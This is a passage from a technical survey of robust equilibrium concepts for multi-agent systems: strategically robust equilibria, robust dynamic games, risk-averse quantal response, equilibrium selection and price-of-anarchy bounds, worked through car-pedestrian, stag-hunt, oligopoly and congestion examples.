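Game theory and control theory offer two extreme ways to handle errors in predicting other agents. A Nash policy is a best response to the policies predicted for the other agents, with no allowance for error. A security strategy maximises an agent's payoff against the worst the others could do, even if doing it would not be in their interest. The H-infinity controller described earlier is the counterpart of a security strategy for systems that change over time. Newer methods between these extremes keep the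 prediction but guard against departures from it, either up to a chosen size or with a chosen penalty on departures.

### A car and two pedestrians

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, use the example of a father and daughter who want to cross the road as an autonomous car approaches. Dörfler, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) give the payoffs in a slide deck of the same title, with the car's payoff first:

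| | Pedestrians wait | Pedestrians cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Car decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Car stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria without randomisation: "maintain, wait" and "stop, cross". The car prefers the first, but if the pedestrians cross with probability q, its average payoff from maintaining speed is 10 − 60q, which is negative once q exceeds 1/6. If both sides play their security strategies, the result is "stop, wait" and nobody moves. Neither concept gives the outcome most people would expect, "decelerate, wait", because a car that is certain the pedestrians will wait does better by maintaining its speed, and a car that prepares for the worst stops.

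Now suppose each side allows the other's behaviour to differ from the prediction with probability up to ρ. If the car predicts the pedestrians will wait, its worst-case payoffs are 10 − 60ρ for maintaining speed, 9 − 14ρ for decelerating and 0 for stopping. Decelerating is best when ρ is between 1/46 and 9/14. Pedestrians who predict the car will stop have a worst-case payoff of 10 − 110ρ from crossing and −1 from waiting, so they wait once ρ exceeds 0.1.

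| Allowance ρ | Equilibria |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.022 | "maintain, wait"; "stop, cross"; one with randomisation |
| 0.022 to 0.1 | "decelerate, wait"; "stop, cross"; one with randomisation |
| 0.1 to 0.643 | "decelerate, wait" only |
| Above 0.643 | "stop, wait" only |

(Lanzetti and colleagues, who solved the game numerically, report slightly higher thresholds of 0.03, 0.11 and 0.65.)

Decelerating lowers the car's payoff by 1 if the pedestrians wait. If they cross 10% of the time, its average payoff is 7.6, compared with 4 for maintaining speed. The payoffs are invented, so the thresholds are not estimates for real roads. But there is some evidence that the Nash prediction is a poor guide on real roads too. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (2023) compared four game-theoretic models of such encounters and found that behaviour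 did not match the Nash equilibrium.

### Strategically robust equilibrium

The outcomes in the table are strategically robust equilibria. In such an equilibrium, every agent's policy is the best one against the worst behaviour in a set drawn around the other agents' equilibrium policies:

πᵢ maximises, over π′ᵢ, the minimum of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, σ) over all σ in B(π₋ᵢ)

Here B(π₋ᵢ) contains every joint distribution σ of the others' actions within a distance ρ of π₋ᵢ. This is an optimal-transport distance, a family that includes the Wasserstein distance, and the designer chooses how far apart any two actions are. In the car game, any two different actions are one unit apart, which gives total-variation distance. If the designer thinks a car expected to stop is more likely to slow down than to keep its speed, they could make the distance from "stop" to "maintain" larger than the distance from "stop"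 to "decelerate".

This ambiguity set surrounds the equilibrium that it helps to define, whereas those in earlier sections surround a fixed nominal model. If one agent changes its policy, the other agents' sets move too. Lanzetti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium still exists under the standard conditions for a Nash equilibrium, for example whenever every agent has finitely many actions. With ρ = 0 it is a Nash equilibrium, and with a large enough ρ it consists of security strategies. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions, these two extremes coincide, so the choice of ρ makes no difference.

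Finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD, the complexity class for which finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is complete, so the added robustness does not put the problem in a harder class. The proof replaces the hard limit ρ with a penalty. An imaginary adversary may choose any actions for the other agents but is penalised λ for each unit of distance from their policies, and each agent chooses its own λ along with its policy. For two agents, the resulting equations have the same form as those for a Nash equilibrium, so the same software can solve them. Finding either kind of equilibrium is still intractable in general. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness may make the computation easier, because finding a security strategy requires only a linear program.

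### When caution raises payoffs

Making a single agent robust normally lowers its payoff when nothing goes wrong. With several agents, robustness can raise everyone's payoff even then, because each agent's caution changes what the others do.

Suppose two agents can each contribute to a project. If at least one contributes, both receive 1, and each contributor loses 0.4. In the Nash equilibrium where both randomise, each contributes with probability 0.6 and earns 0.6 on average. If each agent allows for its partner's probability of contributing being up to ρ lower than predicted, it will leave the work to its partner only when the predicted probability is at least 0.6 + ρ. In the randomised equilibrium, both then contribute with probability 0.6 + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the chance that nobody contributes falls from 16% to 4%, and the average payoff rises to 0.64. At ρ = 0.4, both always contribute,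 and the average payoff returns to 0.6. The game also has two equilibria in which one agent does all the work, which persist until ρ reaches 0.4.

Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and found it in several other games, including one where four firms choose how much to produce. A two-firm version shows who loses from it. Suppose each extra unit of output lowers the price by 1 and the first unit earns a margin of 30. A firm that allows for its rival producing ρ more than predicted behaves as though its own unit cost were ρ higher. If both firms do this, each produces (30 − ρ)/3.

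| Allowance ρ | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 100 |

At ρ = 7.5 the firms produce exactly what a cartel would, without any agreement, and buyers pay 5 more per unit. An outcome can therefore be better for every agent in the model but worse for people outside it. To a regulator, the firms' behaviour would look much like the collusion in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy.

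### An imaginary adversary in dynamic games

Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly on a shared state. Each agent i minimises a robust cost:

Jᵢ = max over d of [ agent i's cost if the others do d − mᵢ × sum over time of |dₜ − u₋ᵢ,ₜ|² ]

An imaginary adversary chooses d, the actions of all the other agents, while u₋ᵢ is the actions their policies prescribe in the same state. The number mᵢ sets the adversary's penalty for choosing a d that differs from u₋ᵢ. In a strategically robust dynamic equilibrium, no agent can lower its robust cost by changing only its own policy.

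As mᵢ grows, the penalty for deviating becomes too large for the adversary to deviate, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Reaching H-infinity control as mᵢ falls to zero requires a second penalty, s|dₜ|², on the size of the adversary's actions, since otherwise nothing limits them in that case. With both penalties, the adversary's total penalty is smallest when its action is m/(s + m) times the action that the policies prescribe. If s = m, for instance, the agent plans for half of the help that the policies prescribe.

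The leading example in the paper has two agents and a state that grows by 5% per step if left alone:

x′ = 1.05x + u₁ + u₂

Each agent's objective penalises the square of its own corrections and the error at the end. Each scores better if the other makes the corrections, so in the Nash equilibrium each removes only about 3.3% of x per step for most of the horizon, and x is multiplied by about 0.98 each step. If either agent made only half its planned correction, x would stop shrinking.

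Velasevic and colleagues then set m₁ = 1.2 for agent 1 and leave agent 2 fully trusting, which lowers the factor to 0.464. Agent 1 now removes 58.6% of x by itself, and agent 2 free-rides on this caution by doing almost nothing. Agent 2 could even push the wrong way by half of x at every step without making x grow. But the caution raises agent 1's cost for an initial error of 1 from about 0.03 to 0.44.

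The result also requires that only one agent be cautious. If both use 1.2, each removes about 4.6% of x and the factor is 0.958. Each again relies on the correction it predicts the other will make, so if one stopped acting, x would grow by 0.4% per step.

The earlier *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game* (2020) limits how long the adversary can act instead of penalizing it. A car plans as if the other drivers will be distracted, and possibly dangerous, for an initial period and then return to equilibrium play.

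### The coupled Riccati equations

With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, one can compute the equilibrium backwards from the last step, as in H-infinity control. Let agent i's action be Kᵢx, let its adversary choose Lᵢx for the other agent, and let Pᵢx² be agent i's robust cost from the next step on. In the two-agent example, the gains at each step satisfy

Kᵢ = −Pᵢfᵢ

Lᵢ = Kⱼ + Pᵢfᵢ/mᵢ

fᵢ = 1.05 + Kᵢ + Lᵢ

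where j is the other agent and fᵢ is the factor per step that agent i plans for. The calculation then replaces Pᵢ with

Kᵢ² − mᵢ(Lᵢ − Kⱼ)² + Pᵢfᵢ²

and moves one step back. The equations are coupled because Kⱼ appears in agent i's equations. When only agent 1 is cautious, P₁ settles at 0.615 and f₁ at 0.952. Agent 1 thus prepares for its partner to push the wrong way by 0.488x, although the actual factor is 0.464.

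Velasevic and colleagues prove that the recursion gives the only equilibrium that holds from every state, provided that three conditions hold at each step. Each agent's own problem must have a single best action. Pushing harder must increase the adversary's penalty by more than its benefit, which in the example means mᵢ > Pᵢ. The linear equations for all the gains must have exactly one solution. *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* had established this finite-horizon result earlier in 2026.

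### How much robustness gives a single equilibrium

If the agents instead commit to all their actions in advance, the theory also covers general convex costs and limits on the actions. It guarantees a single equilibrium when the agents' costs curve sharply enough relative to the coupling that the deviation penalties create. For two identical agents, the condition is m² < 4ab, where a measures the curvature of an agent's cost in its own actions and b the corresponding curvature for its adversary.

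In the paper's illustration, a = 2 and b = m + s − 1. Without a penalty on the adversary's actions (s = 0), the condition holds for m between about 1.17 and 6.83. Above this range, each agent's plan depends too strongly on the others' plans, and below it the adversary is not restrained enough. With s = 1, the condition holds for every m below 8, so lowering m further to increase robustness does not violate it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails it may still have only one equilibrium.

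Games without a final step are harder because an ordinary linear-quadratic game of this kind may have no equilibrium with constant policies, or several, and no known algorithm finds one from every starting point. Velasevic and colleagues show that robustness helps if each agent's H-infinity problem, which treats the other agents purely as disturbances, has a solution. For any ball of feedback gains around zero that is large enough to contain those solutions, if every mᵢ is small enough, the ball contains exactly one equilibrium in constant linear policies, and the agents reach it by repeatedly choosing their best responses.

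The proof uses a contraction argument, with a matrix of sensitivities that measure how far agent i's best gain moves when agent j's gain changes. These sensitivities shrink in proportion to mᵢ, so the matrix's spectral radius falls below 1 when the mᵢ are small enough. The theorem gives no threshold for mᵢ in a particular system, and it does not rule out other equilibria outside the ball.

A unique equilibrium can also be unstable. Suppose three agents correct a shared error, x′ = x + u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and each agent's cost is x² plus the square of its own correction, with s = 8. As m approaches zero, each agent's policy approaches the H-infinity policy for γ = 2, which would remove 75.8% of the error if one agent acted alone. Together, the three agents turn x into −1.27x, so the error grows. The theorem still applies because the charge s also enters each agent's ordinary cost as a credit for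 the other agents' effort, so the cost can be finite even though the error grows.

With m = 1, there is an equilibrium in which each agent removes half the error, and the factor is −0.5. More distrust therefore makes this group less safe. After computing the combined policy, a designer should multiply it out, which is easy, instead of relying on uniqueness.

### What the experiments show

The experiments are all small simulations. In two of them, Velasevic and colleagues made a single agent robust and then disturbed the others:

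| Test and measure | Trusting policy | Robust policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents, random bias: 5th-percentile cost | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Two agents, random bias: median cost | 5.18 | 4.40 |
| Two agents, random bias: 95th-percentile cost | 43.74 | 33.03 |
| Network, no interference: cost to centre | 2.45 | 4.51 |
| Network, two hostile neighbours: cost to centre | 19.70 | 9.18 |

In the first test, two agents had three steps to bring a state from 1 to 0, and the partner's actions carried a constant random bias. Robustness cut the worst costs by about a quarter but made the best outcomes somewhat worse. The second test used a star-shaped network, in which a central agent and four neighbours tried to reach a state of 5 within 20 steps. When two neighbours turned hostile, a central agent that trusted its neighbours ended at 2.22, while a robust one ended at 4.21.

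The network result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the hostile neighbours followed the policy of the imaginary adversary that the robust centre had prepared for. The benefit was smaller under random bias, which is a fairer test.

A third experiment simulated four vehicles in a lane, each trying to keep a gap of at least 20 from the one ahead. When the gaps started at 5, those between nearly trusting vehicles (m = 1,000) rose towards 20. Those between more robust vehicles (m = 160) settled above 20 and were wider towards the back of the line. When the gaps started at 20, the two settings behaved identically. The published runs contain no unexpected braking, so they don't show whether the extra room would make the line string stable.

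In the last experiment, four firms built up inventory over ten periods. When they competed for market share, each firm's return rose from 3.69 to 5.46 as m fell from 0.4 to 0.05. When they instead sold into a market whose price fell with total supply, the return was 46.3 at m = 5, peaked at 53.0 at m = 2, and fell to 48.5 at m = 1. Velasevic and colleagues attribute the gains to lower investment and supply, so the gains raise the same concern as the two-firm example. They also found that total costs fell over part of the range of robustness in the two-agent and network tasks, where the agents share a target and no outside buyers lose.

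The uniqueness theorem does not cover the vehicle and inventory games. In every case tested, the algorithm converged to a point that meets the conditions for an equilibrium, but other equilibria may exist.

### Risk-averse quantal response

Another approach changes the model of the agents themselves. In a quantal response equilibrium, agents choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. As the mistakes become more frequent, play approaches uniform randomness, not caution. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, add an aversion to the risk that the other agents create. In a form given by Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, each agent maximises

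min over p of [ expected payoff against p + KL(p, π₋ᵢ)/τ ] + ε × (randomness of πᵢ)

The adversary again chooses the other agents' behaviour p, with a penalty for departing from their policies that is now measured by KL divergence. A larger τ makes the agent more risk-averse, and a larger ε makes it more random. As ε approaches zero, the result is a Nash equilibrium if τ also approaches zero, and a security strategy if τ grows without limit.

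Like the KL sets for robust Markov games, this penalty rules out any action with zero predicted probability, so if the pedestrians are predicted to wait with certainty, the car maintains its speed, however large τ is. The randomness term prevents this by giving every action some probability. Suppose the pedestrians cross 1% of the time. Maintaining speed has a higher average payoff than decelerating, 9.4 against 8.9. With τ = 0.1, the risk-adjusted payoffs are −6.1 for maintaining speed and 8.7 for decelerating, so the car decelerates. An agent's protection therefore depends on how random it believes the others to be, whereas an optimal-transport ball covers actions even when their predicted probability is zero.

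Risk-averse quantal response equilibria are easier to compute. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with enough risk aversion and randomness, efficient algorithms can find them in every game with finitely many actions and a fixed number of steps. The amounts needed do not depend on the payoffs. In 13 experimental games, the parameters needed to match people's average play to within 1% fell within the range the proof covers. But the parameters could differ between games, so the match is better evidence that the model is flexible than that it can predict behaviour in a new game.

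*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the results to games without a final step. Under stronger conditions on risk aversion, randomness and discounting, the learning algorithm's update is a contraction, so learning converges. The paper also gives conditions under which the equilibrium is unique and changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs.

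Qu and colleagues studied whether such agents cooperate better. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1, and each is penalised for its own effort. In the Nash solution, each pushes 1/3, which leaves the object 1/3 short of the target. With τε = 1, each pushes 0.4, which is the best joint solution, but as τε approaches 2, each pushes nearly 0.5 and both are worse off than under Nash. Qu and colleagues also prove that, in a class of symmetric two-player games, enough risk aversion on both sides rules out any given level of free-riding. This is consistent with the example where agent 2 left the work to agent 1, since only agent 1 was cautious there.

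They then built the idea into a standard training algorithm. Their agents cooperated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the ordinary version, which learned to free-ride. They also ran a small, preliminary test with language models.

### Deviations larger than planned

No deviation budget is certain to be large enough, so it matters how quickly the payoff can fall once deviations exceed it. In the car game, with ρ = 0.1, a decelerating car is guaranteed an average payoff of 7.6. If the pedestrians cross with probability 0.3, it averages 4.8. Each extra percentage point of crossing probability lowers its average by 0.14, compared with 0.60 for a car that maintains its speed. More generally, when the transport distance is of the simplest type, as here, the value λ from the computation is the most that each further unit of deviation can lower the average payoff.

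The dynamic version has no fixed boundary to cross. Because Jᵢ is a maximum over everything the others could do, agent i's actual cost is at most Jᵢ plus the penalty for what they actually did. For agent 1 in the example with m₁ = 1.2,

cost ≤ 0.615x₀² + 1.2 × (sum of squared deviations by agent 2)

where x₀ is the initial error. This bound holds for deviations of any size, but it is useful only if their sum stays small. If agent 2 reacts to the state by pushing 0.6x the wrong way, x grows at every step, and so do the deviations and the bound. H-infinity control has the same weakness.

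### Several agents deviating together

Lanzetti and colleagues allow for shared flaws by drawing the ball around the joint distribution of the other agents' actions rather than around each agent separately. Suppose each of three other agents misbehaves 2% of the time. All three misbehave together about eight times in a million if their flaws are independent, but 2% of the time if they share a flaw. A total-variation ball of radius 0.02 around the joint distribution includes the shared flaw but not three independent flaws, because with independent flaws at least one agent misbehaves 5.9% of the time. A radius of 0.06 covers both.

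The choice of distance can weaken this protection. If the distance between joint actions is the number of agents that deviate, a failure of all three has distance three, and a budget of 0.02 allows it at most 0.67% of the time. This distance would be a poor choice for copies of one model, whose joint failures are no less likely than individual ones.

In the dynamic version, ten agents that each deviate by 0.1 in the same direction push the state as far as one agent that deviates by 1, but their squared deviations add up to only a tenth as much. The adversary will therefore spread its push over all the agents it controls. When every agent acts on the same one-dimensional state, as in the error-correction system, the adversary's problem has a finite solution only if m + s exceeds (N − 1)Pᵢ, where N is the number of agents, so the minimum penalty on deviation has to rise with the size of the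 group.

These guarantees also protect each agent only while it follows its own policy. A car that plans to decelerate is safe from a high-speed collision even if the pedestrians cross, and pedestrians who plan to wait are safe even if the car speeds. If the car fails to slow 2% of the time and the pedestrians cross by mistake 2% of the time, the chance of both errors happening together is 0.04% if they are independent, but up to 2% if they have a common cause, such as fog. Neither agent's robust payoff accounts for both errors happening together, so a designer who wants to limit collisions has to bound that probability directly.

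## Which equilibrium: selection, and bounds that hold for all of them

In the game between the car and the pedestrians, suppose a company trains its car in simulations that settle on the equilibrium "maintain, wait", while the pedestrians have learned "stop, cross" from other cars. The car maintains its speed, the pedestrians cross, and both sides get their worst payoffs in the table, −50 and −100. Each side plays its part of a different equilibrium, so a guarantee about what happens at equilibrium doesn't cover the collision.

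More agents make a mismatch more likely. If ten agents are trained separately and each is equally likely to learn either of two conventions, the chance that all ten match is 2/1,024, or about 0.2%. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because if the players use strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

A designer can try to predict or arrange the equilibrium that the agents will reach, or can look for a bound that holds at all of them. (Enough robustness can also leave only one equilibrium, as in some of the dynamic games above.)

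### The stag hunt

The standard example of this problem is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In software, the stag could be a new protocol that works only if both agents adopt it. An agent's payoffs are:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | h | h |

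If the other agent hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag has an average payoff of 4q and hunting hare has a payoff of h, so stag is the better choice only if q is above h/4. For any h between 0 and 4, the game has three Nash equilibria: both agents hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability h/4.

Suppose a shift raises h from 1 to 3. Both equilibria remain, but an agent now needs to be 75% confident that its partner will hunt stag before doing so itself, up from 25%. Agents that learn the game from scratch, each starting with 50% confidence that the other will hunt stag, settle on stag before the shift and on hare after it. Their payoffs fall from 4 to 3, even though the shift only made one option better. If one agent learned before the shift and the other after it, the first hunts stag alone and gets 0.

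A population that already hunts stag may carry on as before, since everyone is close to 100% confident that the others will hunt stag. But it is more fragile when h is higher. Stag remains the better choice until hare-hunting newcomers exceed 75% of the population at h = 1, but only 25% at h = 3.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that deploying a powerful AI system is itself a shift of this kind, because it changes which strategies are available and what each one yields. The timing and scale of a deployment could determine which equilibrium a society ends up in, and habits and infrastructure could make that equilibrium hard to leave. They base this on earlier research into tipping points, not on measurements of AI agents.

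In a larger group, an agent needs more confidence that each of the others will join the hunt. If the hunt succeeds only when all N agents join, and each joins independently with probability q, stag is better only if q to the power N − 1 exceeds h/4. With ten agents, q must exceed about 86% at h = 1 and about 97% at h = 3.

### When the equilibrium itself jumps

A small shift can also replace the equilibrium. In the fishing game of Shi and colleagues, legal fishing gives the fisherman a payoff of −1 per step. Illegal fishing gives 0, or −20 if it is punished, which happens with probability p, so its average payoff is −20p. The officer prefers to patrol only if the fisherman breaks the law.

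At p = 0.049, illegal fishing has an average payoff of −0.98, slightly higher than that of legal fishing. The only Nash equilibrium is illegal fishing with patrols, and punishments build up until the fisherman loses his licence at the hundredth. At p = 0.051, the average payoff of illegal fishing falls to −1.02, so the only equilibrium is legal fishing without patrols.

The fisherman's average payoff changes by only 0.02, while the officer's falls from 2.90 to 1. An agent switches between two actions when they are about equally good for it, so the switch barely changes its own payoff but can still have a large effect on others. A test of one agent's own performance can therefore miss such a jump.

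Shi and colleagues show that robustness removes the jump between these two cities. If each agent allows for p being up to 0.005 higher or lower, the fisherman plans for a worst case of −1.08 in one city and −1.12 in the other, and fishes legally in both. But the jump has only moved to a nominal p of 0.045, where the fisherman's worst case now crosses −1, so cities with p of 0.044 and 0.046 would have different robust equilibria.

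A bound that holds for all approximate equilibria is less sensitive. In both of the original cities, each of the two outcomes is an equilibrium to within 0.02 per step, so a bound with that tolerance already covers the jump.

### Theories of selection

Game theorists have proposed several rules for predicting which equilibrium agents will reach. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it gives every agent more than any other equilibrium does. In a game with two agents and two actions each, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if the product of the losses each agent would suffer by being the only one to deviate is larger than at the other equilibrium. In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is the better one against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action.

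| | h = 1 | h = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from leaving "both stag" alone | 3 | 1 |
| Loss from leaving "both hare" alone | 1 | 3 |
| Payoff-dominant choice | stag | stag |
| Risk-dominant choice | stag | hare |

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed both criteria in 1988 and gave priority to payoff dominance, though Harsanyi later dropped it in favour of risk dominance. Payoff dominance assumes that each agent recognises the better equilibrium and is confident enough that the others will act on it. Messages can supply that confidence if the agents have no reason to lie. In this stag hunt, an agent that plans to hunt hare gets h whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from a false promise. If hunting hare gave a higher payoff when the partner hunted stag, an agent that planned to hunt hare would also promise to hunt stag, and the promise would carry no information.

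Risk dominance assumes instead that agents are very uncertain about one another. That assumption fits agents from different companies that meet for the first time, but not agents with a long history together.

Stochastic stability predicts which equilibrium will prevail when agents play repeatedly and occasionally make mistakes. Suppose that ten agents each choose the best reply to the shares of stag and hare in the last round, but do the opposite by mistake with probability 1%. At h = 3, three simultaneous mistakes are enough to end an all-stag pattern, because they reduce the share of stag to 70%. This happens about once in 8,800 rounds. Ending an all-hare pattern takes eight simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds. The population therefore hunts hare nearly all the time. At h = 1, the numbers are reversed, so it hunts stag nearly all the time.

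An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become very rare. In symmetric games with two actions, stochastic stability generally selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, and the agents don't need to reason about one another.

But the prediction can take a very long time to come true. With 100 agents, ending the all-stag pattern at h = 3 requires 26 simultaneous mistakes, which would take about 3 × 10²⁸ rounds to occur. A real population of that size would stay where it started unless something else moved it.

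The theory also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the 100 agents are copies of one model, and a shared fault makes all of them err together once in a million rounds, shared faults will cause almost every switch. These switches are equally likely from either equilibrium, so the population spends about half its time in each, and risk dominance no longer predicts which one it will favour.

### Conventions and mediators

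Designers can also choose the equilibrium. A convention is a public rule, such as driving on the left, that specifies which equilibrium every agent should play. It needs no enforcement if each agent expects enough others to follow it. In the stag hunt, "always hunt stag" works at h = 1 if agents expect more than 25% compliance, but at h = 3 they must expect more than 75%. A convention can therefore fail after a shift even though it still specifies the best equilibrium.

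A mediator sends each agent a recommendation. For example, a traffic light could signal the car to maintain its speed and the pedestrians to wait, or the car to stop and the pedestrians to cross, each half the time. If both sides follow the signals, the car's average payoff is 5 and the pedestrians' is 4.5. Neither side gains by disobeying, because each pair of recommendations is a Nash equilibrium.

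More generally, the mediator needs a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by disobeying after it hears its own recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is not enough, as Roughgarden (2015) shows in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*. In his example, four agents choose among six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and the delay on a server equals the number of agents using it. The mediator fills either the even or the odd servers, with two agents on one of them and one on each of the others. The average delay is 1.5, and no agent could lower it by committing in advance to a fixed server. But an agent told to use server 2 knows that server 3 is empty and can cut its average delay to 1 by moving there.

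The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear inequalities, so a mediator can compute the best correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game. But the mediator has to know every agent's payoffs, be able to communicate with all the agents, and have their trust. A platform that hosts all the agents might meet these requirements, but a mediator for agents on the open internet is much less likely to.

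### A bound at every equilibrium

In the stag hunt, an agent can always get h by hunting hare, so its expected payoff is at least h in every coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). When h rises from 1 to 3, this lower bound rises with it, although the likely outcome gets worse. A bound that holds for all equilibria can improve while actual performance declines, because it doesn't indicate which equilibrium will occur.

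The price of anarchy measures how bad the worst equilibrium can be. When agents have costs, it is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any joint choice could achieve. Roughgarden's method for bounding it uses a property called smoothness. Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost under the joint choice s, and let C(s) be the sum over all agents. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of joint choices s and s*,

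Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

The left side adds up the cost each agent would incur if it alone switched from its part of s to its part of s*. If λ and μ are small, the other agents' choices can do only limited damage to an agent that makes this switch.

Let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* the joint choice with the lowest total cost. No agent gains by switching alone, so

C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

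If μ is below 1, rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*)

This proof uses the equilibrium condition only to compare each agent's choice with a fixed alternative s*ᵢ that does not depend on the others' choices. In a CCE, no agent can do better by committing in advance to such an alternative, so averaging the same inequalities over the distribution of joint choices proves the same bound for every CCE.

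It also covers agents that never settle down. If they play repeatedly and each has some average regret per round, then

average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*) + (sum of the agents' average regrets)/(1 − μ)

The last term disappears in the long run if every agent's average regret falls to zero. As Roughgarden points out, the reason for the low regret doesn't matter, so the designer doesn't need to know the learning algorithms or the equilibrium.

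Agents can get close to a CCE fairly quickly. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that a standard learning method reaches an approximate CCE, where the bound weakens only in proportion to the approximation error, in a number of rounds that is logarithmic in the number of options. For costs between 0 and 1, one such method brings an agent's average regret below 0.05 within about 460 rounds if it has ten options, and within about 920 if it has a hundred.

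### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. Suppose every delay is affine, meaning it has the form ax + b, where x is the number of agents using the resource and a and b are not negative.

Let x be the number of users of a resource under s, and x* the number under s*. An agent that switches to its part of s* finds at most x + 1 users there, including itself. The switching agents' costs on that resource therefore add up to at most (a(x + 1) + b)x*. For any whole numbers y and z that are not negative,

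y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²

Setting y = x* and z = x bounds the part that contains a, and the part that contains b is at most (5/3)bx*. Adding up over all resources shows that the game is smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The price of anarchy is then at most

(5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2

This limit can be reached. Suppose three agents each have a main server and a backup server, and the delay on any server equals its number of users. Each agent can run its job either on its own two servers or across the other two agents' main servers and the next agent's backup.

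- If everyone stays at home, each agent has a delay of 1 on each of two servers. The total is 6, the lowest possible.
- If everyone spreads out, each agent has a delay of 2 on each of two main servers and 1 on a backup. The total is 15.

Both are equilibria. If one agent alone left the second and returned to its home servers, it would be one of three users on its main server and one of two on its backup, so its delay would still be 5. If we based a guarantee on the first equilibrium, we would promise a total delay of 6, but the agents could settle at 15, which is 5/2 times as much.

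Similar bounds exist for other settings. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* covers the first and last rows below, and *Learning in Games* (2016) lists the values for the others.

| Setting | Guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Congestion games with affine delays | Total cost at most 2.5 times the lowest |
| The same, with each agent a negligible share of traffic | Total cost at most 1.33 times the lowest |
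| First-price auction for one item | At least 63% of the best total value |
| All-pay auction | At least 50% of the best total value |
| Several second-price auctions at once, under conditions on values and bids | At least 50% of the best total value |

For congestion games, Roughgarden proves that covering every CCE doesn't weaken the worst-case bound. For any class of delay functions, smoothness gives the best bound that holds across the class, even if the bound only has to cover Nash equilibria without randomisation. This fails for some narrower classes of games. If each agent uses one server, can choose any server, and faces affine delays, the worst ratio without randomisation is 4/3. But in the game with four agents and six servers, agents that choose at random have an average delay of 1.5 when 1 is possible, so the ratio is 1.5.

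Some games have no finite smoothness bound. In Roughgarden's example, agents build a network and all have infinite cost if it splits into disconnected parts. Even when the networks in s and s* are both connected, switching one agent from its strategy in s to its strategy in s* can disconnect the network. Smoothness therefore gives no finite bound where combining parts of two good outcomes can be catastrophic, as it was for the car and the pedestrians.

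### What survives a shift

The proof of the 5/2 bound does not use the number of agents, the layout of the network or the values of a and b. So if agents join, servers slow down or routes close, the ratio is still at most 5/2 once the agents have low regret under the new conditions. Few of the guarantees in earlier sections allow for changes this large.

The absolute delay can still rise. If every server in the three-agent example becomes ten times slower, the lowest possible delay rises from 6 to 60, and the bound rises from 15 to 150. A designer who needs to keep the delay below a fixed limit needs a separate bound on the lowest possible delay.

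A shift can also take the game outside the class. Suppose the delay on each server becomes the square of its number of users. If everyone spreads out, each agent's delay is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, and an agent that returned home alone would raise its delay to 9 + 4 = 13. Spreading out is therefore still an equilibrium, but its total delay is now 4.5 times the minimum.

Agents may also keep using policies that they computed for the old conditions. Roughgarden extends the bound to approximate equilibria, where no agent's cost exceeds what it could get by deviating by more than a fraction ε. For affine delays, the ratio becomes

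(5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε)

If the agents are in equilibrium for delays that are wrong by a factor of up to 1.05 in either direction, ε is at most 1.05² − 1, or about 0.10, and the ratio is at most 2.9. If the delays are wrong by a factor of up to 1.2, the ratio is at most 4.6. This formula gives no bound for factors above about 1.73.

Garrido-Merchán suggests using the price of anarchy to diagnose poor performance. If performance falls short of the optimum by no more than the price of anarchy, the system may be working as specified, and only a larger gap points to a learning failure. In the three-agent example, a better learning algorithm would not reliably reduce a total delay of 15, but a rule that keeps agents on their own servers would.

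All of these bounds apply to averages. For example, the 5/2 bound allows a total cost ten times the minimum in up to a sixth of all rounds. The total cost also leaves out everyone who isn't an agent in the game, such as the buyers who paid more when two firms became cautious.

### Games with a changing state

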